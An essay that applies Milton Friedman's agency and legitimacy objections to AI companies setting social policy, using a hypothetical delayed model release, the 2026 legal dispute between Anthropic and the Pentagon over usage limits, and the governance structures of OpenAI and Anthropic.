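# Friedman's legitimacy argument applied to AI companies that set social policy

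## Friedman's objection and what it assumes

The free-market economist Milton Friedman held that executives should run a company for profit, within the law, and leave social goals to individuals and governments. People mostly argue about this view, known as the Friedman doctrine, in connection with pollution, wages or corporate charity. It is also relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, which decide, largely by themselves, how safe a model must be before release, who may use it and who shares in the gains.

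Friedman's objection to decisions of this sort combines two objections that he did not separate and that many of his readers still confuse. The agency objection is that an executive works for the owners and may not spend their money on goals they did not choose. The legitimacy objection is that making social policy is a function of government, so the public must use a political process to choose and check whoever does it. The owners' consent answers the agency objection but not the legitimacy objection, because the owners are not the public.

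### The essay, step by step

Friedman argued in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), an essay for the New York Times Magazine, that only people can have responsibilities, so any claim about what "business" owes society must be a claim about particular people, mostly corporate executives. In his view, an executive is an employee of the owners and should run the company as they wish. That generally means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and what Friedman called ethical custom. In private life, the executive may give to his church or leave to join the army, but he is then spending his own money and time. Henderson (2020), an economist who defends Friedman, says he learned the principle at eleven, when his brother hired him as a caddy. He stopped to help a stranger look for a lost golf ball, and his mother told him that the time had belonged to his brother.

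If "social responsibility" means anything, Friedman argued, it must mean acting against the owners' interest. He imagined an executive who holds down a price to help fight inflation, cuts pollution by more than the law and the company's own interest require, or hires the hard-core unemployed ahead of better-qualified workers. Shareholders pay if profits fall, customers pay if prices rise, and employees pay if wages drop. Any of them could have given the money to the cause directly, and the executive adds something of his own only when he spends it differently than they would have.

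When governments tax and spend, they take people's money and choose the public purpose it serves. Democracies constrain that power with constitutions, parliaments and courts, and divide it among branches. Friedman's executive holds all of it, as "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist", and is chosen by shareholders. They are entitled to choose him only because he serves them. Once he serves public purposes, he is in effect a civil servant, and Friedman thought it intolerable for shareholders to keep choosing civil servants. He had already asked in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) whether "self-selected private individuals" can decide what the social interest is. Marianne Bertrand, an economist at Chicago's business school, expressed the same worry in a talk that Chicago Booth (2021) quoted, saying that people should not decide which social objectives an electorate cares about just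 because they happen to run companies.

Friedman also had practical doubts. An executive knows how to make and sell a product, but he wasn't chosen for expertise in inflation, and he has no way of knowing what share of the burden his company should carry. Shareholders may fire him, and customers and staff may leave for less scrupulous rivals. The doubt about expertise has less force for AI safety than for inflation, since the people who build a model often know its faults better than any official does. They have no similar advantage in judging how much risk the public should accept for a given benefit.

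Friedman expected the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, and he rejected it on principle. He thought people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get undemocratically what they could not get democratically. That description fits a campaigner whose tax proposal parliament has voted down, but it fits less well when the hazard is new and no legislature has considered it, because nobody has yet tried and failed to persuade a majority.

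Friedman's doctrine has more exceptions than its reputation suggests. Elrick and Thies (2018), in *The Social Responsibility of Business*, searched academic websites and got 4,980 hits for the essay's headline and 416 for the clause that confines profit-seeking to honest competition. Friedman accepted that people may found a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, and that its manager then owes them that service and not a profit. He did not object to a proprietor who gives up his own returns. He also saw that "responsible" conduct is often profitable. For example, a large employer that improves its town may find it easier to recruit. He used the term "window-dressing" for presenting such profit-serving acts as social responsibility. He disliked the practice but admitted that he could not consistently tell executives to stop, since he would then be asking them to exercise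 social responsibility.

Friedman still opposed regulation. He warned that executives who talk as if profit were shameful will end up under "the iron fist of Government bureaucrats". His example in the 1962 book was U.S. Steel, which cancelled a price rise that April after President Kennedy's public anger and threats of reprisal. Friedman reasoned that if the price of steel really is a public matter, the public authorities will not leave it in private hands for long. In a talk that the Cato Institute published in 1999, he told a computer industry audience that they would regret having called in the government against Microsoft. Henderson finds it ironic that a man with these views assigned social goals to the state. The essay does assign such goals to politics, but Friedman did not want politics to take on more of them.

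### A three-month delay

A hypothetical case shows how the two objections differ. A company has a new AI model ready, and it will earn $1 billion more by releasing now than by waiting three months. The executives wait to run safety tests that no law requires. They believe the tests will remove a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $200 billion, an expected harm of $4 billion. The delay will not pay for itself through a better reputation or fewer lawsuits. If it did, it would be ordinary profit-seeking and Friedman would not object.

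Suppose the company is an ordinary corporation and a pension fund owns 2 per cent of it. The fund loses $20 million. It bought the shares to make money, and nobody consulted it. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors of an ordinary corporation may weigh other people's interests only where this also serves shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Both objections apply here. The executives spent the fund's money on a goal it had not chosen, and they settled a question of public safety without a public mandate.

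The agency objection loses most of its force if the company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and requires any share certificate to carry a conspicuous notice of the company's status. The fund would still lose $20 million, but it would have bought its shares knowing that the directors might do something like this. The objection keeps some force for investors who bought before the company converted. Cooley notes that since 2020 a Delaware company has been able to convert without the supermajority vote it once needed, and that shareholders who object no longer have the right to an appraisal of their shares.

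The legitimacy objection is unchanged. Shareholders elect the directors. The intended beneficiaries have no legal claim on the directors, and only shareholders can sue over the balance the directors strike. To sue, they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, if that is less, so the pension fund just qualifies.

Shareholders who can sue may still lose. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation. MPower Financing, a lender to international students, had accepted a rescue that would let two investors raise their stake from about 25 to about 85 per cent by converting debt into shares at $2.25 each. An earlier funding round had valued the shares at $15.50. Other shareholders sued. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery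 Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court held the directors did not have to aim only at the best value for shareholders, as directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must. The court dismissed the suit, largely because the shareholders had challenged only the financial side of the decision. Directors of such a company are therefore fairly free to serve its mission, but outsiders cannot make them do so.

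Suppose, finally, that two founders own every share. The whole $1 billion loss is theirs and they chose it, so the agency objection disappears. Friedman would have dropped the legitimacy objection too, but his reason was conditional. He wrote that a proprietor may impose costs on employees and customers, but is much less likely than a large corporation to have monopoly power, so the side effects will tend to be minor. That reasoning fits a corner shop better than a leading AI company. Suppose three months' use of the model would have been worth $400 million more to customers than they paid for it. They lose little of that if a rival sells something comparable, but all of it if no rival does. In that case, two people have decided how much safety is worth for every hospital and software firm on the waiting list.

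If the company instead releases at once, it takes the $1 billion and leaves outsiders with the 2 per cent risk. The agency objection does not apply to the ordinary corporation or the founders' company, because the owners get what they want. Directors of the public benefit corporation would breach their duty if they gave the risk no thought. Whoever owns the shares, though, outsiders bear an expected cost of $4 billion that they never agreed to, and they cannot vote the executives out. They also may not recover their losses, because limited liability protects the shareholders' other assets. If the company is worth $100 billion, half the damage would go uncompensated. Friedman counted it as taxation when an executive spends customers' money without a mandate, and it is hard to see why putting strangers at risk without one should count as less.

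A defender of Friedman would resist that last step and say that the executive who goes ahead with a release is following the rules, not making social policy. If the rules permit too much risk, the remedy is legislation, such as a licence, a tax on the hazard, or strict liability for accidents. Friedman wrote that setting the framework of law is the responsibility of "the rest of us". This reply is strong because it leaves decisions about public risk with people whom voters can remove, and because a law, unlike one firm's delay, binds careless companies as well as careful ones. The defender can also argue that if ethical custom already forbids exposing strangers to serious danger, an executive who delays is only complying with it, and the owners have no grounds for complaint. But Friedman never spelled out what ethical custom includes, and a new technology has few settled customs.

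The reply also assumes that the legislature has examined the risk and can act in time. If lawmakers have considered the risk and chosen not to intervene, the release has some political authorization. But they have not yet considered much of AI, and their inaction there doesn't amount to a decision to allow it. In the talk published by the Cato Institute, Friedman said that the computer industry moves much faster than the legal process, though he meant this as a reason to keep the government out.

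### Replies to the premises

Thomas Mulligan challenged Friedman's picture of the executive. Mulligan's *A critique of Milton Friedman's essay* (1986) argues that much of the case depends on a questionable paradigm and that a key premise is false. Friedman imagined a wilful, disloyal manager. Mulligan described one who consults and builds a consensus, as Shaw (1988) recounts in *A reply to Thomas Mulligan's critique of Milton Friedman's essay*. An executive who discusses the three-month delay with shareholders and staff before deciding is not spending money without their knowledge, which weakens the agency objection.

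Shaw thought the appeal to consensus missed the point. He argued that an executive who builds consensus still overrides the minority of shareholders who disagree, and that a majority of shareholders has no authority to settle problems like inflation or pollution for a whole country. Friedman had made a similar argument in 1970 about activists who were pressing General Motors through its shareholders. He said some owners were trying to make others contribute to causes against their will. Shaw's point about authority is hard to answer, because consulting people is different from being answerable to them, and the executive chooses whom to consult.

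In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that executives should serve shareholders, but they disagree with Friedman about what shareholders want. They note that some people pay extra for fair-trade coffee or an electric car, and ask why the same people would want the companies they own to pursue only profit. Friedman's answer was that the company should earn the money and the shareholders should give it away. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, but not about cases where the same act produces both profit and harm and nobody can cheaply undo the harm later. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Paying out the profit so that shareholders can donate to gun control may achieve less than not selling the magazines. The AI case looks similar, since a $1 billion dividend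 will not remove the 2 per cent risk once the model is released.

They put this in a small model. A company can act cleanly or dirtily. The dirty action earns π_dirty and does damage *d* to outsiders; the clean action earns the smaller sum π_clean and does none. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for someone who counts it in full, and votes for the clean action when

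λ > (π_dirty − π_clean) / *d*

In the three-month case, the right-hand side is $1 billion divided by $4 billion, so any shareholder who counts a dollar of harm to strangers as more than 25 cents votes to wait. If such people hold most of the shares, the majority wants the delay, and the agency objection is much weaker even in an ordinary corporation, though the outvoted minority can still make Friedman's complaint about General Motors. Without a vote, the executive has to guess whether most shareholders want the delay.

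Some investors do pay for preferences like these. In research that Chicago Booth describes, Barber, Morse and Yasuda found that investors in venture-capital funds with a social aim were willing to give up 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points of return. But those investors had chosen such funds, and the typical shareholder in an AI company may feel differently.

Hart and Zingales raise several difficulties themselves. A shareholder who would vote for the clean action may still sell to a bidder who plans the dirty one, because her few shares will not decide the outcome. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They add that shareholders whose values differ enough may be better off agreeing to pursue only money. If a company acts cleanly and loses its market to a dirtier competitor, the damage may happen anyway, and they leave open whether it is then acceptable for the company to do the harm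 itself. Likewise, the three-month delay saves the $4 billion only if no competitor releases something just as risky in the meantime.

They directly disagree with Friedman about government. They doubt that politics deals with harms efficiently, and they conclude that action by companies is a reasonable substitute when political change is hard to achieve. Friedman called very nearly the same position undemocratic. A shareholder vote does not answer his complaint, because votes go with shares, and people who would suffer in the accident but own no stock have no vote.

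In a 2020 ProMarket article, Zingales restated Friedman's doctrine as a theorem, which holds that pursuing shareholder value alone is best for society if companies face real competition, the law fully corrects any harm to outsiders, and contracts cover every contingency at no cost. Contracts clearly do not meet the last condition, but Zingales thought this the least damaging failure, since businesses that could choose another form keep choosing the one in which shareholders alone appoint the directors.

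He was harsher about the law. His example was DuPont's 1984 decision to dump toxic waste in the Ohio River. The company got away with it for more than thirty years by hiding the danger and influencing its regulators. Anat Admati of Stanford has similarly argued that Friedman took effective law enforcement for granted. In Chicago Booth's account, her example is the Californian utility PG&E, which pleaded guilty to 84 manslaughter charges over a 2018 fire and paid the maximum fine, $4 million.

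Zingales was most worried about the assumption of competition, by which he meant that a company can set neither its prices nor its rules. Friedman knew about monopoly but treated the rules of the game as given, even though large companies help write them. Zingales writes in ProMarket that he knows of no attempt by Friedman to reconcile the doctrine with his friend George Stigler's work on how regulated companies shape regulation to serve their own interests.

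Friedman was aware of the problem. In 1962 he observed that regulatory agencies often fall under the control of the producers they regulate. In the talk that the Cato Institute published, he declined to blame a businessman who goes to Washington to seek special privileges, and blamed the rest of us for letting him get away with it. The position is consistent, but it weakens the defender's reply in the three-month case. If the remedy for a reckless release is legislation, and the company may lobby against that legislation as part of its duty to shareholders, then the company partly shapes the political process that is supposed to authorise the release.

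Zingales concluded that Friedman's doctrine suits a small or medium-sized firm, such as the restaurant chain Chuck E. Cheese, but fails for companies with great market or political power. The leading AI developers are closer to the second group, because they have few close rivals and know things about their products that regulators do not. Zingales wants directors of such companies to owe a legal duty to society, with personal liability if they inefficiently pollute, influence legislation or abuse a monopoly. He considers the public benefit corporation a poor alternative, because he expects directors elected by shareholders to behave as before. Friedman would have disliked the new duty, but it partly meets his demand for a political mandate, since a legislature would require directors to count the harm to outsiders. Shareholders alone would still elect the directors who assess that harm.

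## Who decides how AI is used: the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US government made Friedman's complaint about an AI company, in almost his own terms. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wrote on X about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said that the President and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

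### How the contract broke down

Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out the two uses. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

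In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei's public statement, which Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes at length, gives a different reason for each. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help improve the models. On surveillance, he objected mainly to the law, which lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

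Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that he could not in good conscience agree to the clause.

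The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. According to Lawfare, there was no known earlier case of the government applying such a label to an American firm. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening.

### Two labels, two rulings

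Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The older statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim under it. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email from Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memo supplied the entire case for the label. The day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" on the contract. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but she noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another vendor.

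On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other label, which rests on a broader 2018 statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority took the statute to cover the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test is the company's conduct, "not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever.

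The judges also disagreed with Lin about retaliation. Katsas reasoned from the timeline, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding their relationship and acted only when Anthropic turned down the clause. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had made the related point in March that Anthropic's stance was principled, even noble, but "the refusal itself is not speech". Lin gave more weight to what officials said at the time, including Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

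Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 statute as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces terms the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would take the case. The second label remains in effect while the request is pending.

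The judges were deciding what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that insists on limits. People argued mostly outside court about the separate question of whether a supplier should set such limits.

### Is refusing a contract a kind of legislation?

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, asked in a post that Stratechery quotes whether the military should answer to "our elected leaders, or corporate executives". He argued more specifically that somebody has to interpret words like "autonomous" and "defensive", and decide whether parking a carrier group off another country's coast is offensive. In his view, a supplier with a say in those decisions is making military policy case by case.

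The court record offers some support for this. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A general who has to call a company during an operation faces something like a veto. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and Amodei said it had never objected to a particular operation. An Anthropic executive did question a contractor about Claude's use in one operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

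Luckey's point about wording also applies to the Pentagon's clause, because somebody has to decide what "lawful" means. In practice, the government's own lawyers decide first. Luckey can reply that voters can remove the officials those lawyers work for. That gives the government an advantage over a company, though a weaker one where surveillance is secret. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and mostly sided with Luckey, noted that the National Security Agency, a part of the Pentagon, can interpret surveillance law creatively. He added that one might have hoped telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's.

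Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, answered Luckey in March. Wiblin thought Luckey was using "believe in democracy" for two different ideas: that elected leaders should make policy, and that everyone else must do whatever those leaders ask. He argued that holding elections does not make a state democratic if it can force people to work on projects they oppose. He accepted that a government might reasonably drop a supplier whose moral qualms get in its way, but he objected to punishing the supplier.

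Some of the Pentagon's defenders accept part of this. The America First Policy Institute disagreed with Lin, but Thayer (2026) wrote in its response, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a critical supplier selling to the military while keeping control over lawful uses. On that view, Anthropic could have declined to sell Claude, and its mistake was to offer it with conditions. A conditional offer is not obviously worse than a refusal, since it gives the Pentagon one more option. It becomes worse if the Pentagon comes to depend on the product and the seller then reinterprets the conditions, which is why the telephone call matters.

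Friedman would have asked who was paying, because a refusal can cost a company's owners money even if it forces nobody to do anything. Amodei put a large contract at risk, so the agency objection has some force. It is weaker here than in an ordinary company, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and its investors could expect decisions like this. The legitimacy objection applies only when an executive settles a public question for people who cannot choose otherwise, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else, as it promptly did.

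The arguments for the two limits also differ. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was largely about what the technology could reliably do, like a manufacturer's warning that its ladder will not hold two people. His case against mass surveillance was partly about reliability too, because Anthropic feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its users intended. But he mainly argued that some surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up. Luckey's objection is strongest against this argument, because Amodei was applying his own judgement where Congress had not yet made a rule.

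Thompson wanted to close such gaps with new laws and stronger oversight by accountable officials. He thought cheering on an unelected executive would lead to something more despotic. His remedy is hard to fault as a long-term answer, because a statute would bind OpenAI and every later Secretary of War, while Anthropic's contract bound only its parties. But it doesn't address what a company should sell before Congress acts. Wiblin suggested that a far-sighted Secretary might even welcome contractual limits as a guard against a less scrupulous successor.

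Critics also called Anthropic's supporters hypocrites for demanding government control of AI and then opposing it when it came. Wiblin argued by analogy that someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and takes bribes to let people through. The comparison is harsh on the Pentagon, which had a plausible military reason for wanting no restrictions, but supporting a power is still different from supporting every use of it. Friedman's case for leaving social policy to government rested on legislatures, courts and divided powers as well as elections, so an elected president does not supply all the checks he had in mind. Hegseth's demand came from one department, put pressure on one firm, and carried a threat that a federal judge later found partly unlawful.

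### When the buyer cannot go elsewhere

All this depends on the Pentagon having other suppliers. Hegseth's remark about "many other vendors" weakens his charge that Anthropic was seizing a veto, because a company that is easy to replace cannot veto much. Replacing Anthropic was not quite so easy in February, since it had until recently been the only one of the two rivals with models in classified settings, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Stratechery quotes. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to switch, and in September *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it was close to finishing the classified part. Anthropic's refusal therefore cost the Pentagon money and caused some months of disruption, but it did not decide whether the military would have AI, or on what terms.

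The answer would change if there were only one capable supplier, or if all the capable suppliers insisted on the same limits. The limits would then bind the government much as a statute does, even though no legislature had passed them and voters could not repeal them. Congress could respond by regulating the terms of sale or ordering companies to supply the government, and it has already given presidents some power to compel companies through the Defense Production Act. Wiblin's worry about forced work would still apply, but a rule that Congress had debated and courts could review would have a much better claim to obedience than a three-day ultimatum.

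The Pentagon also had market power over Anthropic, and could do it more damage than a customer that simply bought elsewhere. Thompson pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google host Anthropic's models and also hold Pentagon contracts, so Hegseth's order to contractors, read literally, would have destroyed the company. He thought the order went beyond the law. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

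Thompson's other argument, which he called "much more basic and brutal", was about power. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasoned that if AI is that powerful, a company that insists on the final say over its models is building a rival to the American military, which no state will tolerate. He concluded that the company must accept a subordinate place, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader. Friedman had made a milder version of this prediction about steel prices.

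Wiblin replied that Thompson had moved from predicting what governments do to accepting it. He also doubted that fear of a rival power explained this case. A government with that fear would presumably regulate the whole industry and bring legislation to Congress, rather than single out the company that had been most forthcoming about the danger. Lin's findings support him, since the government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. But Wiblin's reply does not refute Thompson's premise. As models become more capable and fewer companies can build them, a refusal to sell becomes less like an ordinary supplier's choice.

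Wiblin also cited a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in which almost twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to be able to limit what the military does with their products as wanted the military to be free to decide. That counts against the claim that Anthropic was defying the public, but it doesn't amount to authorisation. Someone can like a limit and still think Congress should set it. Friedman also demanded that the public be able to choose and dismiss whoever makes such decisions, and a respondent who changes her mind next year has no way to remove Amodei.

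### Decisions that reach people who are not customers

The Pentagon is an unusually strong customer, with lawyers of its own and plenty of money to spend elsewhere, which most people affected by an AI company's decisions lack. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to deploy its new model, Claude Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports in the court file, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos some weeks after the President had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

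A restricted release like this may well be the careful choice. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair or exploit them, so it makes sense to let defenders start first. But Anthropic still had to decide who counted as a defender. A small hospital outside the programme has to wait, though it may be running the same faulty software as a bank inside it. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once, the hospital would have had the tool, but so would attackers. Both choices distribute risk among people who never dealt with the company, so Wiblin's defence that declining to sell is not ruling is weaker here than it was against the Pentagon. Anthropic briefed officials, which helped them prepare, but the company made the decision itself.

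When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei conceded, "No one. Honestly, no one." He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he supported regulation. In June 2025, he had written in the New York Times opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and calling for a national standard that would make leading developers disclose how they test their models and handle serious risks.

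His proposal would address only part of the objection. Lawmakers and the public would learn how a company makes its decisions, which they need to know before they can sensibly take over any of those decisions, but the company would still make them. Under a disclosure rule, the hospital would have learned why it had to wait for Mythos but would have had no one to appeal to.

Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, raises the same problem about a model's values. Anthropic trains Claude on published principles that it calls a constitution. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri welcomes this openness but argues that it doesn't give the principles democratic legitimacy, because the people who live under them did not write them. He adds that people can know the principles and still not know how a model reached a particular answer. He proposes that ordinary citizens deliberate over the principles and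 that a new kind of court interpret them in disputed cases.

A company can reply that its customers consent. Anyone can read Claude's principles and use another model if they dislike them, and a person who keeps paying has accepted them much as a shareholder accepts a company's charter. That seems about right for a novelist choosing a writing assistant. It is less convincing for an employee whose firm picked the model, and it fails for a job applicant whose application the model sorts, since she is not the customer and may not know that a model was used. Abiri's assemblies would at least give her a voice. But their authority would depend on who convened them, because a company that selects the questions and can ignore the answers still makes the decision.

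## Charters, trusts and pledges as carriers of public obligations

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to build the public's interests into their corporate structure. Each is a public benefit corporation, and each gives special powers to directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put the company's social mission above profit. Investors know about this arrangement when they invest, so the agency objection is much weaker. The legitimacy objection is, if anything, stronger, because these directors and trustees mostly choose one another, whereas shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company.

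### Who appoints the guardians, and who can remove them

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and raised money from investors through a subsidiary it controlled. In October 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that the nonprofit kept control. The foundation appoints every director of the business and can veto major transactions, and its safety committee can block any action by the business that affects safety or security. On those matters, the directors must disregard investors' interests.

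Neither investors nor the public can vote out the foundation's directors. Delaware and California regulate the foundation because of its nonprofit origins, which gives public officials some power over it. But the foundation has put all but one of its directors on the board of the business, so largely the same people oversee the company and could veto its risky releases.

Anthropic relies on a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted trustees with no financial interest in it. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They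 have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence the company mainly through the directors they elect.

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it secured its founders' control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes a single share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. That vote fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Before the listing, outside investors had elected one of those three directors. Public shareholders now divide the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they own. Anthropic warned them, in a passage quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that they "generally will not be able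 to affect the outcome of any matter". Their votes would count if the founders could not agree, because the founders' share would then follow the split in the public vote. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Anthropic justified this in a draft prospectus by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters story reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Friedman's doubts about "self-selected private individuals" apply directly to that claim.

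It is less clear who can now end the trust. Fried and Reiter, writing in May, described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Shortly before the listing, the blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such clause in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the prospectus, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees hold a special class of stock that votes on only a few matters. Public shareholders do not appear able to remove the trust without the founders, who outvote them. If Mowshowitz is right, a power that Fried and Reiter saw as protection for investors now belongs largely to the founders and staff, and the trust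 can restrain the founders only while enough employees would back it.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter call mission guardians "agents without principals" because they act on society's behalf but answer only to themselves. A company can pay a manager more when profits rise, but nobody can measure the benefit to humanity well enough to reward a guardian for it. Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares will press them to give way. Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen, but add that people who face neither dismissal nor a useful incentive may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission. They call that outcome "double trouble" and believe it has already happened at two of the three companies that have had such guardians.

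When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of eleven on which it would fill only two seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove any of the nine. Unilever controlled finance and operations, while the board looked after the brand and a social mission that was mostly about sustainability, charity and farming methods. For two decades the company and the board settled their disputes in private. The board says its objections saved a factory in Vermont in 2008.

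In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, over Unilever's objections, to end sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licence. Its chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board sent NBC its own statement. Customers boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the two sides went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The board's attempt to end sales in the territories contributed to Unilever's decision in 2022 to give the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there and in Israel permanently.

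Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott had little to do with the company's historical mission, which its charter describes as "nonpartisan", but the directors thought the boycott followed from that mission. Nobody outside the board was responsible for deciding who was right, and a mission to benefit humanity leaves more room for such disagreements than an ice cream company's does. The account may overstate the damage the guardians did, since companies lose chief executives and market value for many reasons. Fried disclosed that he had served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

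The other case is OpenAI. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*). Fried and Reiter consider the episode doubly harmful because investors nearly lost everything and some of the researchers best known for caution later left to start competing companies.

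The harm to the mission is harder to establish at OpenAI than at Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter write only that the board acted "apparently in part" for safety reasons. Stokel-Walker reports that people still dispute what happened, and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. Even if OpenAI became less careful when those researchers left, they may have done useful safety work elsewhere.

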